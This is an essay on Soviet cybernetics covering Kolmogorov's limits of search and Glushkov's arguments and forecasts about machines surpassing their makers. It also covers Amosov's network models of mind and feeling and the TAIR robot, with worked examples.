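Many problems are easy to state but take a large number of trials to solve by trying every possibility. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win from the opening position. But Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no machine will settle this by playing through them all. Kolmogorov held that problems that require such a search will remain beyond the reach of machines at any stage of technology and culture.

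This limit on machines differs from the one that people had tried to derive from Gödel's theorem. The theorem holds even for a machine with unlimited time, whereas Kolmogorov's limit applies to finite tasks that a machine would finish given enough time. He stressed that he had reached it without using the concept of infinity, and doubted that the real problems in the cybernetic analysis of life would require that concept. The limit also gives people no advantage over machines, since a search too long for a computer would be even less feasible for a mathematician.

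Some problems with a large number of possibilities can still be solved without a large search. The number of ways to order a thousand index cards has 2,568 digits, yet a clerk with a good method can put them in alphabetical order with fewer than 9,000 comparisons of two cards. Kolmogorov therefore wanted cyberneticists to ask first which problems one can pose and solve without a large search, because those are the really solvable ones. This is often very hard to tell, since failing to find a short method does not prove that none exists. Mathematicians still cannot rule out short methods for many of the best-known search problems.

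Kolmogorov ended by telling philosophers that he saw no conflict between materialist dialectics and a living being built entirely from discrete mechanisms. He thought people suspected one only because they were not used to finding dialectics where infinity does not appear. He said the dialectic of large numbers is what matters in the analysis of life. The lamp is a simple example of what he meant, since a person can check every way of wiring three switches in a few minutes, but doing the same for five switches would take more than a lifetime.

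## Can a machine surpass its makers? Glushkov's argument and forecasts

Kolmogorov argued that people could in principle build a being as capable as themselves. Viktor Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, was more concerned with machines that surpass their builders. He thought a computer could outdo one person, and even a whole institute of specialists, at work that follows rules, and gave examples from his own computing centre. He also worked on programs that learn rules nobody has given them. But he held that no machine would ever be cleverer than humanity as a whole, a conclusion he based more on the meaning of words than on the limits of machines.

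Glushkov was unusually interested in philosophy. As a schoolboy he worked through Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* until he understood every term, and he had read Hegel before his final year. According to Pikhorovych and Samarskyi (2022), in *Evolution of Philosophical and Socio-Economic Views of Academician Victor Glushkov*, he wrote about twenty articles on philosophical questions, three of them for *Voprosy filosofii*. He published a journal article and a newspaper article in 1963, and a booklet in 1966, all titled "Thinking and Cybernetics". He had already given a report on the subject, which Semkov (1962), in *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics*, credited with putting the dispute over brains and machines on a scientific footing.

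### A person, an institute, humanity

Glushkov (1963), in *Cybernetics, a Powerful Factor in Scientific Technical Progress*, described what computers already did better than people. He wrote the article for a Party journal in Ukraine, and an American government service translated it. He reported that the computer "Kiev" did arithmetic about 200,000 times faster than an experienced operator with a desk calculator.

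His best example was railway planning. A planner has to choose the line's height above or below the natural ground at every point. Gentle slopes need more digging, while steep ones make the trains more expensive to run. The staff of a Moscow transport institute took many months to plan a thousand kilometres, and could compare only some of the possible routes. In 1961 Glushkov's computing centre and the same institute wrote a program that found the cheapest plan in two hours. On average its plans were 10 per cent cheaper than the institute's own. On a thousand kilometres that saved ten million rubles, more than the state had spent on the computing centre since it was founded.

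Glushkov did not explain the method in this article, but it cannot have been a search through every plan. If the line has 100 points, with ten possible heights at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans, which is one of Kolmogorov's large numbers. But if the cost of each stretch depends only on the heights at its two ends, a program can move along the line and store only the cheapest way to reach each height at each point. It compares ten ways to reach each of ten heights, which makes 100 comparisons per point and fewer than 10,000 altogether. The railway is one of the solvable problems that Kolmogorov wanted cyberneticists to look for.

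Glushkov described another case in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in hospital in January 1982, during the last weeks of his life. In a Bessemer converter, air blown through molten iron burns off the carbon in 12 to 14 minutes. If the operators overshot the target of 0.3 per cent carbon, the steel was no good for rails. So they stopped early, waited 30 to 40 minutes for a laboratory analysis, and then blew again. Glushkov's group connected the plant's sensors by telegraph line to the computer in Kiev, which sent back advice. For three days the plant's best operators ran the process without the computer, and for another three days any operator ran it with the computer's advice.

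Output was 10 to 12 per cent higher with the computer, and a similar contest at a soda works gave a gain of 4 per cent. The man whose machine won reported these figures, and both winners were operators working with a machine. Still, the mathematicians who wrote the programs presumably could not have run a converter themselves.

In the 1963 article, Glushkov went further, writing that planning now raised problems that no collective human effort could solve satisfactorily without automation. In effect, he was saying that on some tasks machines outperformed any group of people working without them.

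Glushkov nevertheless denied that a machine could be cleverer than humanity. In "Thinking and Cybernetics", as Pikhorovych and Samarskyi quote it, he argued that future machines would always be creations of human genius, and that the collective human mind always includes whatever people have created to strengthen it. In the same sense, no crane can be stronger than humanity, because humanity's strength includes its cranes. By this definition humanity would stay ahead even if machines did all the thinking, so the definition doesn't show how much of the work will be left for people. Glushkov stated a belief about that but gave no argument for it. He thought it quite conceivable that machines and programs would set tasks for themselves and each other, but he expected people to keep the most important part of knowledge and the choice of society's most general tasks.

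### Turning thought into rules

Glushkov based these claims on the premise that all human intellectual activity is ultimately the transformation of information. He added that any information can be written in a uniform way, for example as numbers, and that any rules for processing it, whether in mathematics or grammar, are combinations of a small number of elementary rules. A universal digital computer can carry out all the elementary rules, in any order. So to automate a kind of mental work, one has to find its rules and translate them into elementary ones. The translation takes skilled people a great deal of time, but Glushkov held that they can always do it.

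*Introduction to Cybernetics* (Glushkov, 1964) starts with "alphabetic operators". An alphabet here is any finite set of symbols, a word is any finite string of them, and an alphabetic operator turns words into other words. Multiplication turns "12 × 12" into "144", and translation turns a Russian sentence into an English one. The algorithm for such an operator can be very simple. If one writes numbers as rows of strokes, so that 2 + 3 is "|| + |||", deleting the plus sign adds them.

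Turing and others had established the point about elementary rules in the 1930s, but the premise about intellectual activity is more doubtful. Kitov had written in 1956 that a machine can do any mental work for which somebody has the rules, and Glushkov dropped that condition. Kolmogorov's argument gives Glushkov some support, since a finite being must have some finite description, but a description can exist without anyone knowing it. A good welder or steelmaker often cannot explain how he judges the moment to stop, so a programmer has no rules to work from. To take over this kind of skill, a machine has to find the rules itself.

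### A program that learns a rule nobody wrote

Glushkov worked on this problem as a mathematician. He connected learning machines with the theory of automata in *Self-organizing systems and the abstract theory of automata* (1962), and studied the perceptron, the best-known learning machine of the time, in *On the question of self-instruction in the perceptron* (1962). The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had invented the perceptron a few years earlier as a simplified model of nerve cells. It adds up signals, giving some more weight than others, and changes the weights when it makes a mistake.

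A small perceptron shows how a program can learn something its author did not know. Suppose a programmer who knows nothing about steel writes a program to advise when to stop the air. An experienced foreman relies on three signs: changes in the flame, the sparks and the sound. The program keeps a weight for each sign, starting from 0. It adds up the weights of the signs present and advises stopping if the total is more than 1. Then it compares its advice with what the foreman did. If it should have advised stopping and did not, it adds 1 to the weight of every sign that was present. If it advised stopping too soon, it subtracts 1 from each of those weights.

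| Signs present | Total | Program's advice | Foreman | New weights (flame, sparks, sound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flame, sparks | 0 | go on | stops | 1, 1, 0 |
| flame, sound | 1 | go on | stops | 2, 1, 1 |
| flame | 2 | stop | goes on | 1, 1, 1 |

After three corrections, any two signs total 2, while one sign alone gives 1. The program now follows the rule "stop when at least two of the three signs appear". It will advise stopping when the sparks and the sound change together, although the foreman never gave it an example of that. The programmer did not write this rule, and the foreman may never have put it into words. Trained by a foreman who goes only by the flame, the same program reaches the weights 2, 0, 0 after two corrections.

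A program can also change how it learns. Suppose it may choose between corrections of 1 and corrections of 2, and keeps the size that gets it to the right answers sooner. With the foreman who goes by the flame, a correction of 2 gives the weights 2, 0, 0 at once, so the program will keep that size. But a program that makes only corrections of 2 can never learn the two-sign rule, so the change that helped it learn from one foreman prevents it from learning from another. All its weights will be even numbers. One sign alone must not stop the air, so no weight can be above 1, and an even number that is not above 1 cannot be above 0. The weights of two signs can then never add up to more than 1.

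This kind of improvement is real, but only relative to a test, which in this example a person chose. One could add a level at which the program also revises the test, but it would need a standard for that too.

### Chairs and ceilings

Glushkov was proudest of a program that learned from sentences. He recalled that he worked out the algorithm in 1962 and his colleague Anatoly Stogniy wrote the program. It took in Russian sentences and built a network recording which words go together. With this network it could reject "The chair stands on the ceiling", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Glushkov called the result a rudimentary picture of the world.

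An invented miniature shows how such a program can go beyond what it receives. Give it four sentences:

- The table stands on the floor.
- The chair stands on the floor.
- The table stands in the kitchen.
- The lamp hangs from the ceiling.

The program might follow the rule that two things which appear in the same setting are of the same kind, and that whatever holds for one holds for the other. Tables and chairs both stand on the floor, so it will accept "The chair stands in the kitchen", which nobody gave it. It will reject "The chair stands on the ceiling", because nothing in its sentences stands on a ceiling. But if it is then given "The lamp stands on the floor", it will put lamps and chairs in the same class and accept "The chair hangs from the ceiling", as lamps do. A program that draws its own conclusions can therefore draw wrong ones that its author did not put in. The rule can be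 made stricter, for instance by requiring two shared settings, but the program will then need more sentences to learn anything.

A program like this processes the word "chair" but has no experience of chairs, so it does not answer Yaroshevsky's old complaint that machines have no grasp of sense. But nobody codes its choices by hand, whereas linguists did so for the Georgetown translation program.

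Glushkov presented the work in Munich in 1962, at the congress of the International Federation for Information Processing. By his own account, it caused a sensation among the Americans, who had nothing like it, and got him elected to the federation's programme committee. Then Stogniy moved to another subject, Glushkov had no time for the algorithms, and the work "withered away". Glushkov thought it should have led to machine translation.

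### "Only what people put into it"

The standard objection to the idea that a machine can surpass its makers is that a program contains only what people have put into it. Ada Lovelace made this point in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine, which she thought could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Lyapunov told his audiences something similar in 1954. Glushkov recalled, with some malice, that two designers of the first Kiev computer had argued against cybernetics in the years when it was persecuted. By his account, they argued that they knew what machines could and could not do because they built them.

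Glushkov accepted part of the objection. He wrote in the 1963 article that machines, however perfect, would always remain a creation of human labour. But he also expected them to construct new physical theories and prove new theorems, and nobody can enter a theorem into a machine before someone knows it. These views are compatible because a program can have consequences that its author does not know. When Euclid wrote down the axioms of geometry, he in one sense put in every theorem that follows from them, but he did not know most of those theorems, and mathematicians were still finding new ones two thousand years later.

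The claim about what follows also needs correcting for a learning program, because the perceptron's final weights follow from both the program and the foreman's examples, and the programmer supplied only the program. An objector can fairly answer that the foreman is a person too, so the knowledge still came from people. That answer is less convincing for the American engineer Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved by playing against itself. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight or ten hours of play such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

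Samuel argued in 1960 that any intentions the machine seemed to have were its programmer's, or derived from them by rules the programmer had laid down. This is compatible with Glushkov's claim, because a program can exceed its author in skill while still working toward the aim the author gave it. The draughts program worked only toward winning at draughts because Samuel had set up the scoring that way.

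If "put in" covers everything that the surroundings supply, the objection applies to people as well. A person's abilities come from heredity, upbringing and experience, none of which he chose, yet we still say that a pupil has surpassed his teacher. The outside origin of a machine's abilities therefore doesn't by itself show that the machine can't surpass its makers, though there may be other reasons to think so.

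### Proof, step by step

Glushkov put the automation of mathematical reasoning first in his programme for artificial intelligence. He thought reasoning was the easiest part of communicating with a machine in ordinary language, because logicians had already formalised some of it. He took on long-term research only if he could divide it into stages that were each useful on their own, and for this work he chose algebra as the first stage.

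That stage produced the MIR computers, whose name stands for "machine for engineering calculations". Vladimir Kitov (2023), the son of Anatoly Kitov, dates the MIR-1 to 1965 and the MIR-2 to 1969 in *Пионер информатики и кибернетики*. The machines were no bigger than a desk, and the MIR-2 had a screen that the user could write on with an electronic pen.

Other computers of the time carried out only very simple instructions, and a separate program had to translate an engineer's formulas into them. John von Neumann had recommended this simplicity. Glushkov thought it sensible as long as each binary digit needed at least one valve, and expected it to become pointless once factories could make circuits cheaply. So his designers built a language close to ordinary mathematics into the hardware. By his account, everybody, including Lebedev, sharply criticised the idea.

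The MIR-2's language, Analitik, let it work on formulas as well as numbers. For example, a machine that works only on numbers can calculate that the integral of 2*x* cos(*x*²) from 0 to 1 is about 0.841. Working on the formula itself, a machine can substitute *u* for *x*², whose derivative is 2*x*, and reduce ∫ 2*x* cos(*x*²) d*x* to ∫ cos *u* d*u*. This gives sin(*x*²) plus a constant, which can be used to find the integral over any interval.

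Glushkov said that the MIR-2 computer found quite difficult substitutions for integrals by itself, and that not every university lecturer in mathematics could do such integrals. He still called the machine a primitive artificial intelligence. Mathematicians had known the rules for transforming formulas long before cybernetics, he said, and in the common-sense view, copying those rules into a machine does not count as intelligence.

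Proving theorems was much harder, and Glushkov concluded that classical mathematical logic was unsuitable for it. Proofs in formal logic consist of very small steps. If ten rules apply at each step, a proof of twenty steps is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences. Human mathematicians take far bigger steps and leave out whatever their readers will find obvious. Glushkov wanted a logic that worked more like this, which he called practical mathematical logic.

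In 1970 he proposed a plan under the name "evidence algorithm", where "evidence" means obviousness. A mathematician writes a proof in a formal language close to the usual one, and the machine fills in every gap it can. Take the claim that the square of an odd number is odd. A weak program needs every line:

- An odd number has the form *n* = 2*k* + 1.
- So *n*² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1.
- This equals 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, which is again odd.

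A stronger program can do the algebra alone and needs only the first line. For a still stronger program, the claim is obvious and needs no written proof. As the program improves, more counts as obvious and the person has less to write. An advantage of this plan is that even a half-developed program is a useful proof checker. When Glushkov dictated his memoirs, a machine built for proofs was still only a prospect.

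Glushkov's group in Kiev also began a series of systems, called "Proekt" (Project), to automate the design of computers. The first ran in 1970. Glushkov thought a person still had to supply the ideas for a new architecture. The system could then refine the design and optimise it against several criteria at once, which no one could do by hand. He therefore did not see Proekt as the start of machines that improve themselves without limit.

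Glushkov also recalled his failures. In 1959 he asked for a mechanical hand on a cart that could read instruments and turn knobs. He found nobody who liked working with mechanics and gave the job to a man who, he said, could do nothing else. Glushkov believed that with good workshops the institute would have had the world's first such hand by 1963. That is doubtful, because by 1961 an industrial robot was working in an American car factory and a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had connected a mechanical hand to a computer. However, neither machine had vision, and Glushkov's hand was supposed to have a simple form of it.

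### The forecasts

Glushkov prided himself on not making rash predictions. In the late 1950s many scientists expected machines to translate better than professionals within five years. He said that he soon saw that they were underestimating the difficulty, perhaps because he had studied philosophy, and that he made no such forecasts. Most of the predictions he did make have no dates, so it is hard to judge whether any of them are late.

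**Translation and reference work.** In the 1963 article, Glushkov wrote that the basic principles were already clear for machines to translate, write abstracts of scientific papers and answer patent inquiries. In 2026 people use programs for all three every day, but the principles were not clear in 1963. Today's translation programs learn from very large collections of text, which makes them more like his program about chairs and ceilings than the rule-based systems most people then put their hopes in.

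Glushkov hoped that the time was "not too distant" when cybernetics would help to develop the foundations of mathematics and natural science, and not only do the calculations. This took longer than he hoped. In 1996 a program by the American computer scientist William McCune settled a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. By 2026 programs were proving many new results.

In his only forecast with a calendar year, Glushkov warned that if the country tried to solve all its new economic problems just by hiring more administrators, the entire adult population would have to work in management, planning and accounting by 1980. He wanted a single automated system to collect and process information nationwide. By 1964 a commission under him had drafted plans for a network of more than a hundred computing centres in Soviet cities, connected to about twenty thousand at factories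 and other organisations. The heads of the Central Statistical Administration opposed the plan that autumn, and the state never built the network as he had planned.

By 1980 the Soviet Union had not built the network, and its population had not become clerks. This does not refute the forecast, because it assumed that planners would solve all the problems, and they left many unsolved.

The CIA took the general idea seriously. In a survey of Soviet research on artificial intelligence, based mainly on open publications available by 1 May 1964, it judged that machines able to optimise decisions about the economy or national strategy would contribute strongly to a relatively monolithic system such as the Soviet one.

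Glushkov also calculated that if the number of scientific workers kept growing at the current rate, the whole population of the world would be scientists in 100 to 150 years, or between about 2060 and 2110. The arithmetic is plausible. If, for illustration, there were two million scientists among three billion people, their number would have to double ten or eleven times, which fits the period he gave if it doubled every ten to fourteen years.

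Glushkov inferred that science could keep up its pace only by automating research. But growth at a constant rate rarely lasts. The number of researchers began to grow more slowly long before machines could do much of the work, and in 2026 only a little over one person in a thousand is a researcher.

Glushkov's boldest idea was "information immortality". Pikhorovych and Samarskyi, who do not date it, describe it as the claim that a computer can record anyone's consciousness, which will go on working there after the person dies. The idea follows quite naturally from his premises. If thinking is the transformation of information by rules, and a universal computer can carry out any rules, then a computer with all of a person's rules and memories should think as that person did. The telegraphed man in Kolmogorov's lecture rests on the same idea.

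Pikhorovych and Samarskyi find the idea very naive. Like Ilyenkov, they reject the view that consciousness is a function of a separate brain. They think Glushkov made up for this mistake by bringing practice into his definition of thought, since he wanted to model thinking in order to automate mental work. This seems generous, because the passage they quote describes the purpose of cybernetics and does not define thought.

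Their philosophical objection is also weaker here than against an artificial mind built from nothing, because a recorded person would already have spent a lifetime among people. It would be harder to say whether the recording was the same person. Two copies started on the same day would soon have different memories, so they could not both be that person in the ordinary sense.

No one has come close to testing any of this. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has at least 100,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out some of what one would need to know about how the cells behave.

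## Amosov's models of mind and emotion

Nikolai Amosov, a heart surgeon who ran a department at Glushkov's institute, wanted to build a working model of a whole mind, with needs, feelings and a will as well as reasoning, whereas Glushkov wanted to automate mental work by finding its rules. Amosov did not expect physiologists to explain the brain soon enough to help, so he proposed building the model from informed guesses and correcting it later. His most important guess was that feelings determine what a mind attends to and what it does next.

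### From surgery to the mind

Amosov had trained as an engineer as well as a doctor, and in the late 1950s he designed a heart-lung machine. His department worked on the premises of his clinic, according to *TAIR Autonomous Robot*, a history it wrote. He formulated his hypothesis about the brain in 1964 and published it as a book in 1965. The English translation, *Modeling of thinking and the mind*, was published in New York in 1967.

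Amosov gave his reasons in *Моделирование сложных систем* ("Modelling Complex Systems", 1968), a popular booklet. Illness, the upbringing of children and social relations all make people unhappy, he wrote, because people do not know how to control complex systems. Engineers could control a machine so completely that they could rebuild it from nothing, but doctors were still arguing over whether diseases start in the nerves, the hormones, heredity or a virus. He thought such systems were too complex for a human brain to picture, and hoped computers would compensate for this limit.

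Amosov used surgery to illustrate the kind of control he had in mind. Before a difficult operation, the team cools the patient with a heart-lung machine, adjusting the flow, temperature, gas mixture, blood volume and drugs. The team cannot follow a fixed schedule because nobody can fully foresee how the body will respond. Amosov suggested trying each step on a computer model of the body, then on the patient, and then correcting the model from the patient's response. He described human thinking in much the same way. A person keeps a simplified model of the world, tries out actions on it in imagination, acts, and compares the result with the plan.

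### Heuristic modelling

Amosov used the term "heuristic modelling" for building a working model from specialists' hypotheses before anyone has measured the parts. He arrived at it by rejecting two other methods. He considered an exact copy unattainable even for a single cell, because its large organic molecules are not quite identical. He thought a program made of blocks, each with its own algorithm, was suitable for limited tasks such as diagnosis, translation or even "machine conversation", but not for an organism or a mind, in which many things happen at once and affect one another. For these he wanted a network of linked elements that influence one another and whose activity changes over time.

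In his booklet Amosov gives instructions for building one:

1. Decide what the model is for, since this fixes its time scale. A model of acute illness has to follow minutes and hours, and a model of physical training has to follow months.
2. Choose the level at which to start. Organs are enough for studying how a faulty heart valve affects the circulation. A model of cancer has to start from molecules, which he considered impossible for the time being.
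3. Draw the elements and their links. Treat each element as a "black box", list everything that affects it and everything it affects, and drop whatever is unimportant or cannot yet be measured.
4. Give each element a "characteristic", a curve or equation for how its output depends on its inputs and how quickly it responds.
5. Calculate the behaviour of the whole network in short steps of time, compare it with the real system and correct the model.

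The fourth step was the difficult one because physiologists and psychologists had collected many facts, but mostly of the kind "this factor increases that function", without numbers. Amosov thought that measuring the characteristics properly would mean repeating nearly all the experiments, which would take decades. In a heuristic model, the specialist therefore estimates the curves from scattered data and experience, runs the model and adjusts the estimates. Amosov called such a model a modern form of hypothesis and expected it to help experimenters decide what to measure.

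The obvious weakness is that a specialist who may redraw any curve can make a large network reproduce almost any behaviour he already knows about. A network of 100 elements with five inputs each has 500 curves to adjust, often more than the number of observations available to check them. Agreement with the facts after so much adjustment proves little. A fairer test is whether the adjusted model predicts something that its builder did not use in adjusting it. Amosov warned that results should be treated cautiously as long as the characteristics were rough and the diagram reflected its author's opinions. But he also counted the ease of correction as an advantage, and remarked that a heuristic model that will not settle into a steady state is easy to correct.

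Amosov disliked the common name "neural networks" for these models, because an element can stand for an organ or a person as easily as for a nerve cell. In his model of the mind, one element stands for a pattern of cells that represents an object, a word or a feeling, so the model needs far fewer elements than a brain has cells. Kolmogorov had expected a similar reduction in size for models of conscious thought.

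### From signals to meanings

Amosov regarded all knowledge as modelling. In his view, knowing a thing means having a group of nerve cells, joined by well-used links, whose pattern reflects it. He arranged these patterns, or units, in levels, with receptors such as the light-sensitive cells of the eye at the lowest level. In his example, an object excites the receptors *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*. Receptors *a* and *b* excite unit *A* on the second level, *d* and *f* excite unit *B*, and *A* and *B* together excite a single unit on the third level that represents the whole object.

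Units can also respond to a sequence. Suppose one receptor switches on and off in the order 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. One unit on the second storey responds to 101, another responds to 110, and a unit on the third storey responds when 110 follows 101. Amosov called patterns in space "letters" and patterns in time "words". He used the same mechanism to explain foresight. A person who knows a word well recognises it from its first letters. Similarly, an animal that has often seen a wolf crouch and then spring can run before the attack, because the crouch alone excites the unit for the whole sequence.

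In Amosov's model, the matching is only approximate, so many similar pictures excite the same higher unit. This saves a vast amount of memory but loses detail, so nobody can reconstruct the exact picture from the top unit. Two observers with different units will also find different meanings in the same scene. Amosov thought that any system that selects information, including a machine, is subjective in this way.

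In Amosov's model, speech adds a second set of units, words, to the images. He identified this set with Pavlov's second system of signals. Words start out as labels for images, but they can later create images of things a person has never experienced. His example was the image of hell, which can affect a believer at least as strongly as something he has seen.

### What feelings do

Feelings are also units in this scheme, and they represent the state of the body and the inborn programs for feeding, defence and reproduction. Signals from the body, such as an empty stomach, can excite them, and so can perceptions, such as the sight of an enemy.

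In Amosov's model, feelings influence thinking at two points, recognition and action. An animal sees everything, he wrote, but mainly recognises whatever worries or interests it, because its feelings have already strengthened the matching units. The unit for an image is also linked to several possible movements, and feelings settle the choice by making one movement readier than the rest. A dog that meets another dog can fight, run or play, depending on how angry, frightened or content it was beforehand.

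In Amosov's model, a system needs emotion to act. Without feelings, it could recognise another dog but would have no grounds for choosing one action over another.

Amosov held that people differ from other animals because training can make the units of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, strong enough to overrule instinct. Society uses such training to instil feelings such as duty, which can even reverse the biological purpose of the body's actions. He also noted that a person may obey a spoken order that means his own destruction, though the order reaches him only as a faint vibration of the air.

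### The system of amplification and inhibition

In Amosov's model, a single scene excites hundreds of units, which stand for wholes, parts, qualities and possible actions. He thought this could cause chaos, and supposed that the brain has a system to prevent it. He called it the system of amplification and inhibition (СУТ in its Russian initials). At each moment it strengthens the most active unit and damps all the others. He imagined it as a central station that draws its energy from the feelings, with a network branching out to the whole cortex. He called the result attention and considered it the first step of consciousness.

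Amosov's booklet describes this system in words and diagrams, without a formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. A hungry animal is looking at a bush with berries when something rustles behind it. At each moment a unit keeps half of its previous activity and adds its new input. The berries get 2 from sight and 4 from hunger, for an input of 6. The rustle gets 3 from hearing and 1 from fear, for an input of 4. From the third moment the rustling is louder and more frightening, and its input rises to 9. The system then adds 2 to the stronger unit and takes 2 from the weaker.

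| Moment | Berries before | Rustle before | Berries after | Rustle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 10.5 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 13.25 | 11 | 15.25 |

The animal attends to the berries for three moments and then turns round. Without the system, the rustle would already outweigh the berries at the third moment, by 12 to 10.5. So the system keeps the animal at what it is doing and delays its reaction to a warning by one moment.

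If each correction adds and subtracts 4 instead of 2, the animal never turns round, however long the noise goes on, because the activity of the berries climbs towards 16 before each correction and that of the rustle only towards 14. Amosov described this danger in people, though not in numbers. He wrote that a mind can strengthen some of its units so much that its picture of the present and the future becomes badly distorted, and that in a person this ends in mental illness.

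Inhibited units stay active. In the example, the unit for the rustle gains strength while the animal is still looking at the berries. Amosov used this to explain the subconscious, which in his model consists of the inhibited units and is not located in any particular part of the brain. These units keep gathering information about minor matters so that the mind can use it if it becomes important.

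### Consciousness and choice

Attention, in the sense of picking the largest of several numbers, is far too common to count as consciousness by itself. A telephone exchange that puts emergency calls first does much the same thing. Amosov added several further programs for humans. A person can switch off real signals and try things out in imagination without confusing the two, and can tell the present from memories and from guesses about the future. Amosov's model also gives a person units that represent himself ("I") and units that represent other people ("not-I").

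In Amosov's model, a person making a decision imagines an action and notes how pleasant or unpleasant it would feel, taking each of his feelings into account. Then he imagines how other people would feel about it, which also pleases or pains him. He does the same for the other possible actions, stores the results, and carries out the action that promises the most pleasure and the least displeasure. He may do some of this unconsciously.

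Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a colleague asks a tired doctor to take over a night shift.

| | Tiredness | Duty | Colleague's feelings | Family's feelings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +5 | −3 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Agree | −5 | +4 | +3 | −3 | −1 |

This doctor refuses the shift. Another doctor, whose upbringing has given duty twice the weight, arrives at −2 for refusing and +3 for agreeing, and takes it. Amosov explained differences of character this way. He held that what people do depends on how strained their instincts are and how firmly their upbringing has trained the units for morality, and that a small push can send two similar people in different directions. He described training the will as strengthening the units for one's ideals and for self-control.

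The scheme describes a conflict of motives neatly, but it explains less than it appears to. If the second doctor had refused, one could have said that he was more tired than anyone had supposed. The model would be testable only if someone measured the weights in one situation and used them to predict what the same person would do in another. Amosov hoped for such measurements. He also wanted curves showing how people's work, rest, laziness and happiness depend on outside influences, so that planners could compare designs for society, but he did not claim to have either yet.

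### How his colleagues received it

The department's history describes Soviet scientists' reaction to the 1965 book as "weakly aggressive" and gives three reasons why it was no worse. Orthodox physiologists had recently lost much ground in a debate in *Voprosy filosofii* over the foundations of Pavlov's teaching. Psychologists had begun to treat mental processes as the handling of information. Amosov was also a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, which made it awkward to call his theories ideologically unacceptable. The history is hardly neutral, since it calls the book a bible for generations of the department's researchers, and it names none of the critics.

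Kolmogorov's 1961 complaint that enthusiasts started from an extremely simplified idea of mental life applies with some force to Amosov's diagram with a box marked "feelings". Amosov largely conceded the point. He wrote that the obstacles were very considerable and that nobody should expect satisfactory working models of complex systems soon. But he denied that simplicity was a reason to wait, because a crude model that runs can be wrong in definite ways, which verbal theories of the mind seldom are. He noted that a written theory comes to life only in the head of a reader, who understands it in his own way.

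The other objection is Ilyenkov's, that thought comes from life among people and a brain alone does not think. Amosov did take social life into account. His hypothesis concerned the brain of a human being living in society, and other people's feelings enter into every decision in his diagrams. But Ilyenkov required the thinker to have actually lived with others, whereas a modeller can simply label a unit "colleague" and give it a weight. To answer him, Amosov would need a model that acquired such units through upbringing, as he said people do. He regarded learning, especially the growth of new links and units, as among the hardest things to model.

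### Networks that act

In the early 1970s the department turned from diagrams to experiments. In *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks*, Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues (1973) proposed network models for planning, making decisions, forming complex concepts and judging situations, and described some experimental studies. A semantic network represents concepts as points and the relations between them as links. The units in Amosov's networks had activity of their own, whereas semantic networks elsewhere were often only stores of knowledge that a separate program searched. This is presumably why Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina's later paper, *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independant Control* (1975), has "active" in its title. The group also published a book in Russian in 1973 on automata and intelligent behaviour, subtitled "Experience in Simulation".

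Such a simulation is well suited to a creature with drives that has to find its way through an environment. A program keeps numbers for the creature's hunger, tiredness and fear, and raises or lowers them as it moves. These numbers feed the units for food, shelter and danger, and the amplifying system selects which unit directs the next step. The hungry animal above is an example small enough to calculate by hand. With thousands of elements, Amosov warned in 1968, the calculation would take a digital computer so long that the results would lose their value. A digital computer has to draw the brain's simultaneous processes out "into a thread", one operation after another. An electronic circuit whose elements all work at once would avoid this delay, though he considered such circuits very hard to build.

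Amosov's department nevertheless built a robot, because his colleague E. M. Kussul wanted to put a network in control of one. Amosov objected strongly to what he saw as a digression into hardware, but was eventually persuaded. Between 1972 and 1975 Kussul's group built TAIR, the "transport automatic integral robot", which the department calls the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union. It was a motorised cart with three wheels, a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its network used transistor circuits as units and resistors as links.

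The group tested TAIR in the park beside Amosov's clinic. They gave the robot the coordinates of a destination, and it had to drive there without running into people, trees or benches. Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko presented its network in *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (1975) at an international conference on artificial intelligence in Tbilisi, where the group also showed a short film of the robot.

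A network can in principle steer a robot cart without a map. In a simple example, it has three units, for turning left, driving straight on and turning right, and the destination lies ahead and slightly to the right. The destination excites the units by 1, 4 and 3, so the robot drives straight on. When a bench appears in front, the rangefinder inhibits the middle unit by 4. The unit for turning right is now the strongest, and the robot goes round the bench on that side. Once the way is clear, the middle unit is strongest again. The same network would have trouble inside a horseshoe-shaped hedge. Each time the robot turned away from the hedge, the destination would draw it back, and it would have no record of having tried that way before.

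The department concluded from the tests that a hardware network could, in principle, run an entirely autonomous robot. The tests also showed that dealing with a natural environment is complicated for a robot, and that the network would have to be trainable. Amosov's theory required links to grow stronger with use, but a link made from an ordinary resistor cannot, because the resistor keeps its value. The history gives no distances, speeds or failure rates, so it is impossible to say how well TAIR drove. Shakey, another well-known robot of the time, at the Stanford Research Institute in California, planned its movements by logical deduction on a separate computer. Its task was harder than TAIR's, but it worked in easier surroundings, in specially prepared rooms.

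Driving around benches tests the network but has little bearing on Amosov's theory of feelings. Later work also dealt with navigation. Malysh was built in 1979 to study networks that learn, and Gol'tsev and Kussul' continued the work on obstacles in *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network* (1982). In the mid-1980s the Ministry of Defence ordered MAVR, a robot for rough ground with its control circuits inside barrel-shaped wheels.

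### Could a machine have feelings?

Amosov argued that an artificial system could have feelings. He held that complex systems follow programs, and that one can in principle keep a program while replacing the physical processes that carry it out. He considered life itself a set of complex programs in systems built mainly of proteins, and thought it quite conceivable that artificial systems would move, grow, respond to irritation and adapt. He counted feelings as part of the program because they signal what the body needs and select what to do about it.

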